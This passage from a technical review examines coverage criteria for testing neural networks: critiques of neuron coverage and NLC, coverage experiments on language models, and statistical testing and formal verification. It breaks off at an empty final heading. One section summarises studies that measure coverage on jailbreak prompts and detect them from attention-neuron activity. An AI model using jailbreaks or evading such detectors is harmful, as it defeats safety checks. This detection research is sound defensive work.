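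Dong and colleagues found a negative correlation between likelihood-based surprise and robustness on CIFAR-10, with less robust networks tending to have higher surprise on the same images. This can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' positive results for the measure, because they compared test suites on a fixed network and found that suites with more adversarial inputs often covered a wider range of surprise values. Dong and colleagues' results are a good reason not to use coverage to rank networks, but they provide little evidence about which of two suites is the better test of one network.

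*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) also examines network quality. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that higher coverage does not always accompany a better network.

### Raising coverage on purpose

A coverage criterion could be a poor measure of existing test suites and still be a useful target for generating new ones. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) tested this by generating suites designed to increase neuron coverage. The researchers judged the suites on how many defects they detected, how natural the inputs looked, and whether the network's predictions were biased towards particular classes. Bias matters because a suite that pushes a classifier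 mostly towards one label tests few kinds of mistake.

Higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural-looking inputs and more biased predictions. This fits Pei and colleagues' own control experiment, in which aiming for coverage reduced the number of failures.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) extended the question to networks that find people in images. The researchers retrained detectors on inputs from testing with and without a coverage metric. Using coverage did not significantly improve accuracy, and the results for corrupted images were consistent with this. Retraining improved every type of robustness they measured, so the failures were useful to train on, but coverage did not help to find better ones.

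Most of the retrained detectors had lower neuron coverage than the original, but some of the more robust ones had higher coverage. A team therefore could not have relied on coverage during development to tell whether the detector was improving.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* describes a tool for measuring several coverage criteria side by side. It similarly reports that many of the metrics were insensitive to both a test suite's functional diversity and its ability to detect defects.

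### Replies to the negative results

One objection to these studies is that they tested coarse metrics. Sekhon and Fleming call neuron coverage coarse and report finding unusual behaviour even after it had reached 100%. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) gives an example of a two-neuron layer in which images of a single digit activate both neurons, so images of other digits can't raise the layer's neuron coverage, however different they are.

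Finer metrics haven't solved the problem so far. Chen and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections and still found mostly weak or negative correlations for k-multisection coverage. SS coverage, which is more demanding than neuron coverage, did worse. But these criteria all divide continuous outputs into separate states and count them, so the results don't show whether a different kind of measure would do better.

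Another reply is that controlling for a suite's size does not control for its diversity. Raising the share of adversarial inputs may also make a suite more or less diverse, because an attack can change many images in similar ways. A negative correlation could then occur because the suite is less diverse, not because the criterion misses faults.

Kim and colleagues object to judging a coverage criterion by whether it gives higher scores to suites that reveal more failures. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually has much lower coverage than a thorough suite in which every test passes. A suite made up entirely of adversarial images might likewise reveal many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested. It's unclear why a good coverage criterion should score that suite higher than a more thorough one that reveals fewer failures.

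Kim and colleagues write that developers mean much more by faults than adversarial examples. Faults also include mistakes in the model's code and badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. As far as Kim and colleagues know, research on coverage has mostly ignored these other faults.

This is a fair objection to Chen and colleagues' main experiment, but it also applies to the evidence for coverage. The early papers supported their criteria largely by showing that higher coverage went with more adversarial examples. If adversarial examples are the wrong test, the case against coverage weakens and most of the original case for it disappears.

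*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that even a better criterion would not necessarily give stronger assurance of safety. High coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, which could happen simply because the test data share the training data's biases. For example, if a pedestrian detector was trained only on daylight scenes, a large set of daylight test images could activate all its neurons without showing how it performs at night.

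### NeuraL Coverage

Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose a different kind of criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC). The capital L stands for "layer". They argue that a single neuron isn't comparable to a statement in a program, because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are correlated. Their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2023, sets out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it should measure:

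- the continuous outputs of neurons, not just whether they are on or off
- correlations between neurons
- how the outputs of a layer are distributed
- where those outputs are dense or sparse

The other four requirements are practical. A criterion should be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations and update quickly as new tests arrive, and it should have no hyperparameters. The speed requirements matter because the researchers found that existing tools spent over 80% of their testing time calculating coverage. Rewriting the criteria as matrix operations made the calculation more than 100 times faster.

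NLC is based on covariance, which measures how two neurons' outputs vary together. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by their number. The total is the sum over layers:

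```
NLC(layer)   = (sum of |covariance(i, j)| over all neurons i and j) / (m * m)
NLC(network) = sum of NLC(layer) over all layers
```

In the small network with six hidden neurons, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) give first-layer outputs of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). The covariance matrix for A1, A2 and A3 is

```
 0.25   -0.5    0.25
-0.5     1     -0.5
 0.25   -0.5    0.25
```

The absolute values add up to 4, so the layer's NLC is 4/9, or 0.44. The second hidden layer has an NLC of 6.25, which brings the total to 6.69. A higher figure is supposed to mean that the tests explore the network's behaviour more widely.

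Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks, including image and text models, and both classifiers and generators. They report that NLC correlated substantially with a test suite's diversity and ability to reveal faults. A fuzzer guided by NLC found more errors and more diverse ones, with inputs that looked more natural.

### The 2026 review of NLC

Kim and colleagues call the fuzzing experiment properly designed and don't dispute it. They question whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all and whether the experiments on existing test suites support it. Kim and Yoo, who co-wrote the review, had earlier proposed surprise adequacy, one of the approaches that Yuan and colleagues criticise. Most of the review's objections follow from the NLC formula, though, so readers can check them independently.

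Adding tests to a suite normally can't lower its coverage, because a new test doesn't undo what earlier tests exercised. NLC can fall, however, because it depends on the variance of neuron outputs. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests on which it outputs 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

NLC can drop even when the tester repeats a test. In the small network, running (0, 1) a second time reduces every covariance by a ninth, so NLC drops from 6.69 to 5.95.

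Yuan and colleagues solve this by updating the figure only when a new test would increase it, so the result depends on the order of the tests. In the example, if 5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25 and rises to 62.5 when 10 and −10 are added. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and 5 and −5 are ignored because they would lower it.

To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest NLC as a percentage of the highest:

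| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A difference of a few percent between two suites could therefore be due to nothing but the order of the images.

NLC has no upper limit, so no value shows that testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make it as high as possible. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable for an automatic test generator, but not as a rule for when to stop testing.

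Summing the absolute values in a covariance matrix can give the same total for very different patterns of correlation. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which reflects the volume that a layer's outputs occupy. In their example, two matrices have the same sum of 16 but determinants of 56 and 48.

The determinant has its own drawback. It is zero whenever one neuron's output never changes, as with B3 in the small network, which outputs 8 for both inputs. It is also zero if a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and would not fix the problems with monotonicity or test order.

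NLC is meant to describe every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all of Kim and colleagues' measurements. In the small network, the second hidden layer accounts for 93% of the total. The review recommends reporting each layer separately.

The scale of the outputs also affects NLC within a layer. The tenfold rescaling of A1's weights, which changed neuron coverage but not the network's function, raises NLC for the same two tests from 6.69 to 10.94. NLC therefore depends on arbitrary choices even though it has no hyperparameters.

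### The disputed ranking of suites

To compare NLC with other criteria, Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites by quality in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. To test how the criteria handled diversity, they used 10,000 ordinary test images and two sets of noisy copies made from 100 images, one with 10,000 copies and one with 100,000. The ordinary images were supposed to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of copies.

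The researchers expected adversarial images to have higher coverage than ordinary ones if coverage tracked faults, and many existing criteria gave this result. They then added adversarial changes to 1,000 ordinary images without altering the network's predictions. They expected these altered images to have lower coverage than the 10,000 ordinary images because there were fewer of them and they caused no new errors. Only NLC produced this ranking.

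Kim and colleagues reject both rankings. They argue that altered images can be valuable even when the network still classifies them as before, because the changes push them towards the boundary between two labels, where a later version of the network might fail. They tested this with 101 mutants, which are networks with artificial faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46.

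A difference of two mutants is weak evidence for a counterexample, especially without a test of statistical significance. The description also doesn't specify whether Kim and colleagues altered 1,000 images or the whole test set. If they altered the whole set, the experiment doesn't test Yuan and colleagues' argument about the number of images. Still, the result shows that the altered images had some use, and it casts doubt on the idea that their ranking is obvious.

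### Measuring diversity directly

If coverage is valuable because it reflects diversity, a tester could measure diversity without counting neurons. Kim and colleagues describe calculating the distances between the images themselves, between their positions in a compressed representation learned by another network, or between the neuron outputs they produce. These measures can give different results. An adversarial example is almost identical to its original image, but can produce very different neuron outputs.

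The review mentions one promising alternative, input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023. It uses a second network to reduce each input to a few underlying features, then measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, it correlates strongly with fault detection. Because it does not use the internals of the network under test, its success would be stronger evidence for covering the range of possible inputs than for covering neurons.

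Kim and colleagues also used diversity measures to challenge the ranking of the noisy copies. They recorded how often neuron outputs fell into different ranges and averaged this over each suite. They then compared the averages with those of the full CIFAR-10 test set using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

| Source of the 100 images for the copies | Divergence from the full test set |
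|---|---|
| One from each of 100 clusters | 0.00008 |
| Random | 0.00006 |
| All from one cluster | 0.01140 |

The researchers conclude that noisy copies need not be less diverse than the original set if the 100 images are well chosen. A close match shows that the copies are representative, but not that they contain as many different situations as 10,000 separate photographs, because a small random sample often has nearly the same average as the whole population. In another experiment, 40 images were enough to represent the full test set, but the measure used divided that set into only 40 clusters.

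Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies compare criteria on real faults or realistic artificial ones, because no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet. They also suggest building sequences of test suites in which each suite contains all the tests of the previous one. Each suite is then at least as strong as the one before it, so researchers don't need to guess how the suites rank.

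However, this approach would bring back the problem of suite size. Any criterion that can't fall when tests are added will rank such a sequence correctly, and so will the number of tests. Researchers would need to compare each addition with an equal number of randomly chosen tests to find out whether coverage provides information beyond suite size. Guo and colleagues, whose survey includes papers up to April 2025, also call for more standardised evaluation.

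## Coverage measurements on large language models

A large language model is a transformer that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes new neuron values for every token of the prompt and its answer, so a single test gives each neuron many values, whereas an image classifier with fully connected layers gives each neuron only one value per image. A tester therefore has to decide which values count before measuring coverage on a language model.

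Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on six open transformers, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. Four of their datasets are for classifying text, for example by news topic or sentiment, and two are for generating it (translation and summarisation). These models are small compared with the largest modern language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

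### Neurons, tokens and failures

Each block of a transformer has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both modules as neurons, along with the inputs to each module's last set of weights. They leave out the attention module's query, key and value vectors. The module outputs are weighted sums with no ReLU after them, so they have no natural "off" state, and "active" only means above a chosen threshold.

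Researchers also disagree about which tokens to record. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's values over all the input tokens. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only the last token of the prompt, because only that token can draw on the whole prompt. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) records neurons at each step as the model generates text. Its looser version of neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if it is active at any step, while the stricter version requires it to be active at more than a set number of steps.

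Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 2, 0.2 and 0.1 on four tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as covered if the tester uses the average (0.6) or requires only one token to exceed the threshold, but not if the tester uses the last token (0.1). With a threshold of 0.75, it counts as covered only if one token is enough.

Thresholds vary widely too. Zhou and colleagues set them at 0.1 for the smallest of their four models and 50 for the largest, because the models' neuron outputs are on very different scales.

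Boundary and multisection coverage require knowing the range of each neuron's values on the training data. Zhou and colleagues left these criteria out because storing the neuron values for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, and they estimate that those queries are only 0.0002% of the training data. Ren and colleagues included them, presumably because they had fine-tuned each model on a much smaller dataset for a specific task. The ranges would then describe the fine-tuning data, not the model's original training text.

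What counts as a failure depends on the task. For a text classifier, it can still be a changed label. Open-ended answers are harder to check, so Xie and colleagues use other language models to judge whether an answer is untruthful or toxic, though their judgments can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues study jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get harmful output that a model would normally refuse to produce.

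### The cost of each criterion

Ren and colleagues chose criteria partly by how much computation they need. For a suite of |S| tests and a network with m neurons, they put the cost of measuring neuron coverage and sign-sign (SS) coverage at

```
neuron coverage:  |S| * m
SS coverage:      |S| * (|S| - 1) * m^2
```

If the number of tests and the number of neurons both double, measuring neuron coverage takes four times as much computation, and measuring SS coverage takes about 16 times as much. Ren and colleagues left out SS coverage for this reason, although the computation it needs grows only polynomially. For two other criteria, one based on combinations of neurons and the other on paths through the network, it grows exponentially.

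The m² in the running-time estimate is probably too high. For each pair of tests, Ren and colleagues describe one check that finds the neurons that switch and another that confirms only one neuron in a layer did so. A program can run these checks one after the other, in time proportional to m. Even then, measuring SS coverage for 5,000 tests would take about 2,500 times as many neuron checks as measuring neuron coverage, because SS coverage compares the tests in pairs. Leaving out SS coverage was reasonable, but it is the closest counterpart of MC/DC, and the study has no evidence on how it performs on language models.

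### Errors compared with harmless changes

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that changed the model's label and one that didn't. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the label unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. They then added each set of copies to the originals and measured coverage again.

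This is a much better control than the early image experiments had, because both additions are the same size and consist of slightly altered texts. The table gives the percentage-point increase in coverage for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots.

| Criterion | Harmless changes added | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
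| Neuron boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Causality-aware coverage, proposed in 2023, is the share of connections between neurons for which the tests show that one neuron influences the other. Adding texts that contained errors raised strong neuron activation coverage by more than 20 points, but adding texts without errors raised it by almost as much.

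Ren and colleagues give two figures, 0.28% and 0.32%, for how much more coverage rose on average with texts that caused errors than with harmlessly changed texts. Averaging their rounded results for all criteria and model types gives a difference of about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to more than the addition of texts, but the effect is too small to be useful. The errors may not be the cause, since an attack that continues until the label changes may alter more of the text than random noise does.

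Neither version of NLC showed a significant difference for any model type, and adding errors lowered the original version.

### Diversity and the search for failures

Coverage was a much better measure of variety. Ren and colleagues adapted Yuan and colleagues' ranking test to text. They expected 5,000 different texts to have the highest coverage, followed by a larger set of near-copies and then a set of 5,000 near-copies. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on writing tasks. On Llama, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the varied texts, 36.2% for the larger set of near-copies and 26.3% for the smaller one.

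Another experiment doubled a suite of 2,500 texts from one class by adding texts from either the same class or a different one. Strong neuron activation coverage on Llama rose from 29.1% to 32.7% with the same class and to 45.1% with the different class. The criteria gave the expected order in 30 of 33 comparisons.

Both tests are fairly easy, though. A program that compares the texts directly could detect thousands of near-copies, and a tester who has labels can count the classes. The results show that neuron coverage reflects these kinds of variety, but not that it does so better than simpler methods.

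Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer, which altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the label |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria produced 29% more failures, whereas Pei and colleagues had found fewer failures when they aimed for coverage on images. However, the guided fuzzer puts texts that raise coverage back in the queue and alters them again, while the unguided version, as Ren and colleagues describe it, alters only the original texts. Repeated changes may be more likely to alter a label, regardless of why the text was chosen. Guidance by all three criteria also took about four minutes for classification and more than two hours for writing tasks, and a tester could use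 that time to generate more texts at random.

Xie and colleagues used a fairer baseline, in which the fuzzer decides at random whether to keep each new text. On one set of factual questions, 86% of the tests made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fail when their looser neuron criterion guided the fuzzer, compared with 60% when the choice was random. This is better evidence that guidance helps, but the fuzzer deletes and inserts words at random, so some of the questions may no longer have had the expected answer.

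### Harmful and ordinary prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested five criteria on four models with up to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries, then replaced 500 of them with other kinds of prompt, which kept the suite the same size. These are the average changes in coverage across the four models, relative to the original suite:

| Replacement prompts | Neuron coverage, attention | Top-k neuron coverage, attention | Neuron coverage, feed-forward |
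|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary queries | −4.0% | −5.6% | −3.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts | +10.7% | +5.6% | −0.5% |

Jailbreak prompts clearly raised coverage in the attention modules, but plain harmful requests did not. The increase therefore seems to come from the unusual wording of jailbreak prompts rather than their harmful content. It also occurred in two models that had no safety training, and so had no learned refusals to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may partly explain the increase.

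In the three larger models, the difference between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases was greatest at the last token of the prompt and shrank as the models generated their answers.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, made the reverse comparison, starting with a suite of harmful prompts and adding ordinary ones. If neuron coverage tracked harm, the ordinary prompts should have added little coverage. They also tested their own alternative, RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria). The table gives the average increases in coverage on one benchmark, across three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

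| Prompts added to the harmful suite | Five neuron criteria | Six RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| More harmful prompts | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Ordinary prompts raised neuron coverage more than twice as much as successful jailbreak prompts did. The gap was wider on a second benchmark, where the increases were 43.3% for ordinary prompts and 12.9% for jailbreak prompts. Together with Zhou and colleagues' results, this suggests that neuron coverage rises most when new inputs differ most from the tests already in the suite.

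RACC uses 100 harmful prompts to find 64 directions that account for most of the variation in the model's internal values on those prompts. It then measures how far a test suite extends along these directions and which combinations of them it reaches, rather than counting every neuron. Measured coverage rises when a suite of fixed size includes more categories of harm.

But RACC's low score for ordinary prompts is partly a result of its design, because it measures only directions chosen from harmful prompts. It also favors successful jailbreak prompts only modestly. On Vicuna, one of the three models, adding these prompts raised RACC coverage by 7.6%, the same as adding additional harmful prompts of any kind.

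### Completeness, test order and unusual inputs

Guo and colleagues distinguish between using coverage to judge a test suite, to generate inputs, and to select or prioritise tests. Zhou and colleagues also use neuron activity to flag suspicious prompts. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another.

Coverage has the least support as a way to judge whether a test suite is complete. Ren and colleagues tested BERT on 5,000 texts, and it classified all of them correctly. The texts reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, yet small changes to them produced 5,000 errors. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have found none of these errors. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers coverage to 83%, but that figure doesn't show which errors are missing or how many tests would be enough.

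Coverage is more promising for choosing which tests to run first. Zhou and colleagues prioritized prompts that raised coverage more than the average paraphrase did. Across three models, this rule correctly classified 84% to 91% of prompts in a pool that was half paraphrases and half jailbreak prompts. A realistic pool would also contain new ordinary questions, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the rule could prioritize many of those too.

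Xie and colleagues tried prioritising tests likely to produce untruthful or toxic answers, with mixed results. On Vicuna, their stricter neuron criterion had an error of 0.44 on one set of factual questions, compared with about 0.51 for random order (lower is better). For toxic text, its error was about 0.95, worse than about 0.85 for random order. A tester would need to check a criterion on the relevant type of failure before relying on it.

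Flagging unusual inputs has the strongest results, but it hardly uses coverage in the usual sense. Zhou and colleagues count the active attention neurons in each block for a single prompt, then pass the counts to a small neural network trained on 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 jailbreak prompts. Average accuracy was 92% to 95% on three models, compared with less than 50% for a common filter that flags text to which the model assigns low probability. On Llama, the detector also recognised 86% to 100% of jailbreak prompts from three sources outside its training data.

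False alarms could still be a problem. The Llama detector caught 97% of jailbreak prompts similar to its training data but also flagged 4.4% of ordinary ones. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts were jailbreak attempts, the detector would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

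## What full coverage proves, compared with statistical testing and formal verification

Ren and colleagues' experiment with BERT showed that a test suite can reach full neuron coverage and still miss thousands of errors. A stricter criterion might have caught more of them, but even very strict criteria can miss a fault in a network with only three neurons.

### A faulty network that passes

Suppose the correct output is 0 for every input x from 0 to 1, and training has produced this network:

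```
y = ReLU(x - 0.4) - 2*ReLU(x - 0.5) + ReLU(x - 0.6)
```

The three neurons switch on at x = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A test at x = 0 leaves them all off and a test at x = 1 turns them all on, so the two tests put every neuron in both states. Both tests pass because the output is 0 each time, but at x = 0.5 the output is 0.1.

Writing out the formula for each activation pattern shows that the fault is a triangular bump:

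| Input x | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | First | x − 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | First and second | 0.6 − x |
| 0.6 to 1 | All three | 0 |

Activation-pattern coverage requires a test in each row, so the inputs 0, 0.41, 0.59 and 1 give 100% coverage. Their outputs are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so all four tests pass if the tester accepts errors of up to 0.05. The network is still wrong for every input between 0.45 and 0.55, a tenth of the range.

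Some criteria would catch this bump. If k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into ten sections, one section of the first neuron corresponds to inputs from 0.46 to 0.52, and any test there fails. But tests could cover all ten sections and still miss a bump of the same height and a tenth of the width. With more sections, they could still miss an even narrower bump.

A passing suite with full coverage proves that the network gave acceptable outputs on the inputs in the suite, and that each internal state on the criterion's list can be produced by some input. DeepConcolic's coverage requirements all begin "there is an input x", but a safety requirement usually begins "for every input x". Examples can't prove a requirement of that kind without a further argument that extends the results to the inputs between them.

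The missing connection is easy to supply in this network. The output is linear within each row of the table, so the largest error in a row is at one end of it. Tests at 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 would therefore be enough to check the whole range, and the one at 0.5 fails. The same approach is impractical for images, because even a simple box of inputs with 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236.

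### What failure-free random tests show

Random tests can support a claim about untested inputs without any knowledge of the network's internals. Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently from the situations the system will meet in use, and each has the same probability p of causing a failure. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

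```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. In either case, if the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would finish without a failure.

If all values of x are equally likely in use, the three-neuron network fails on a tenth of its inputs. The chance that 29 random tests all miss the bump is less than 5%, whereas the four tests chosen for coverage all missed it. If the inputs in use are nearly always close to 0 or 1, random tests will probably miss the bump too, but the bump will rarely cause a failure.

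The bound depends heavily on how the tester chooses the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Thirty thousand video frames from one sunny afternoon are not 30,000 independent tests of a driving system. Inputs from DeepConcolic or a coverage-guided fuzzer don't count towards n either, because the tool selects them for the internal states they produce.

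Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with, and changing the system normally restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, only a long period without failures can give high confidence that the repair hasn't introduced a new fault. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight.

### Why this can't reach avionics failure rates

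The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Officially, it excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software when engineers treat other risks quantitatively. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

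Applying the 3/n rule to hours instead of tests gives three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. They calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets it:

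| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because stopping at the first failure gives a very uncertain estimate.

Running tests faster than real time is of limited help. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, a control system that processes ten inputs per second can fail on at most about 2.8 in 10^15 inputs. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 10^15 tests, which would take 34 years at a million tests per second. A small network on modern hardware might run that fast, but the tests would also need 10^15 independent, realistic inputs and the correct output for each.

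Another idea is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend reached the target after 23 bug fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also run several independently developed versions of a program and compare their outputs. Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini found that this improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for all of them.

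A tester could also start with evidence from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge, who sees a system run for a given time without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. If the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand.

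Full coverage could justify such a belief only if it had a record of success. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even a development method that has produced ultra-reliable systems in all ten of its past projects has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short on the next one. Neural network coverage has no comparable record, and controlled studies have found little correlation between coverage and faults.

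Statistical testing works better for modest targets. UK nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini told assessors never to assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, 30,000 tests could show that it meets that bound. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. He also argues that following a standard without measuring reliability can mean missing chances to reduce risk.

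### How a verifier proves a property

In formal verification, the user gives a verifier a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region, not just a sample, or to find a counterexample. A complete verifier will always do one or the other eventually, but it may take too long to be practical.

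To check that the three-neuron network's output y never exceeds 0.05, many verifiers start by calculating rough bounds. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs at most 0.6, the second at most 0.5 and the third at most 0.4, so y lies between −1 and 1. These bounds on y are correct but far too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation doesn't account for all three neurons depending on the same x.

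The verifier therefore divides the problem into cases, for example by whether the second neuron is on. If it is off, x is below 0.5, the third neuron is off too, and y is at most 0.1. This bound is still above the limit, so the verifier searches near x = 0.5 and finds that x = 0.49 gives y = 0.09, which disproves the requirement.

If the limit is 0.1 instead, the verifier can prove it with three cases:

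```
second neuron off:                    y <= 0.1
second neuron on, third neuron off:   y = 0.6 - x, so y <= 0.1
second and third neurons on:          y = 0
```

These cases cover all four activation patterns, because the first case includes two of them. DeepConcolic also fixes neurons' states and solves for an input, but it stops once it has an example. A verifier has to account for every case, and it saves time whenever one bound rules out many patterns at once. Researchers call this branch and bound.

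### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that verifying neural network properties is NP-complete and calls it intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. But NP-completeness is a worst-case result and doesn't determine which networks or regions are hard to verify in practice.

The best current evidence comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of them. Small networks count heavily towards that figure, since nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

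These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
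| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system, and the benchmark's 45 networks issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons. A typical property would be that the system must not advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify the benchmark's ten properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. About a quarter of them had a counterexample.

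The networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts come from Collins Aerospace. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much the prediction may change when sensor readings are slightly off. Others require it to move in the right direction as the readings change, or to stay within a stated range under certain conditions. These properties describe behavior an engineer wants from the system, which neuron coverage does not. Seven tools settled all 62 verification problems.

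VGG-16 has far more than a few thousand neurons, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but 77 of their 200 problems remained unsettled. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The size of the input region, the types of operation and the way developers trained the network also matter.

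The success rates depend on the choice of problems too, because benchmark designers often remove the easy ones. A less selective measurement used 10,000 test images on each of six classifiers trained to be verifiable. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the problems, and on 14% for the worst network. These networks are not especially accurate. One CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust for 66.0%, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust for 35.5%.

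Large language models are still far out of reach. The Llama model in Ren and colleagues' coverage experiments has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Even the small vision transformers were difficult.

### What a proof leaves open

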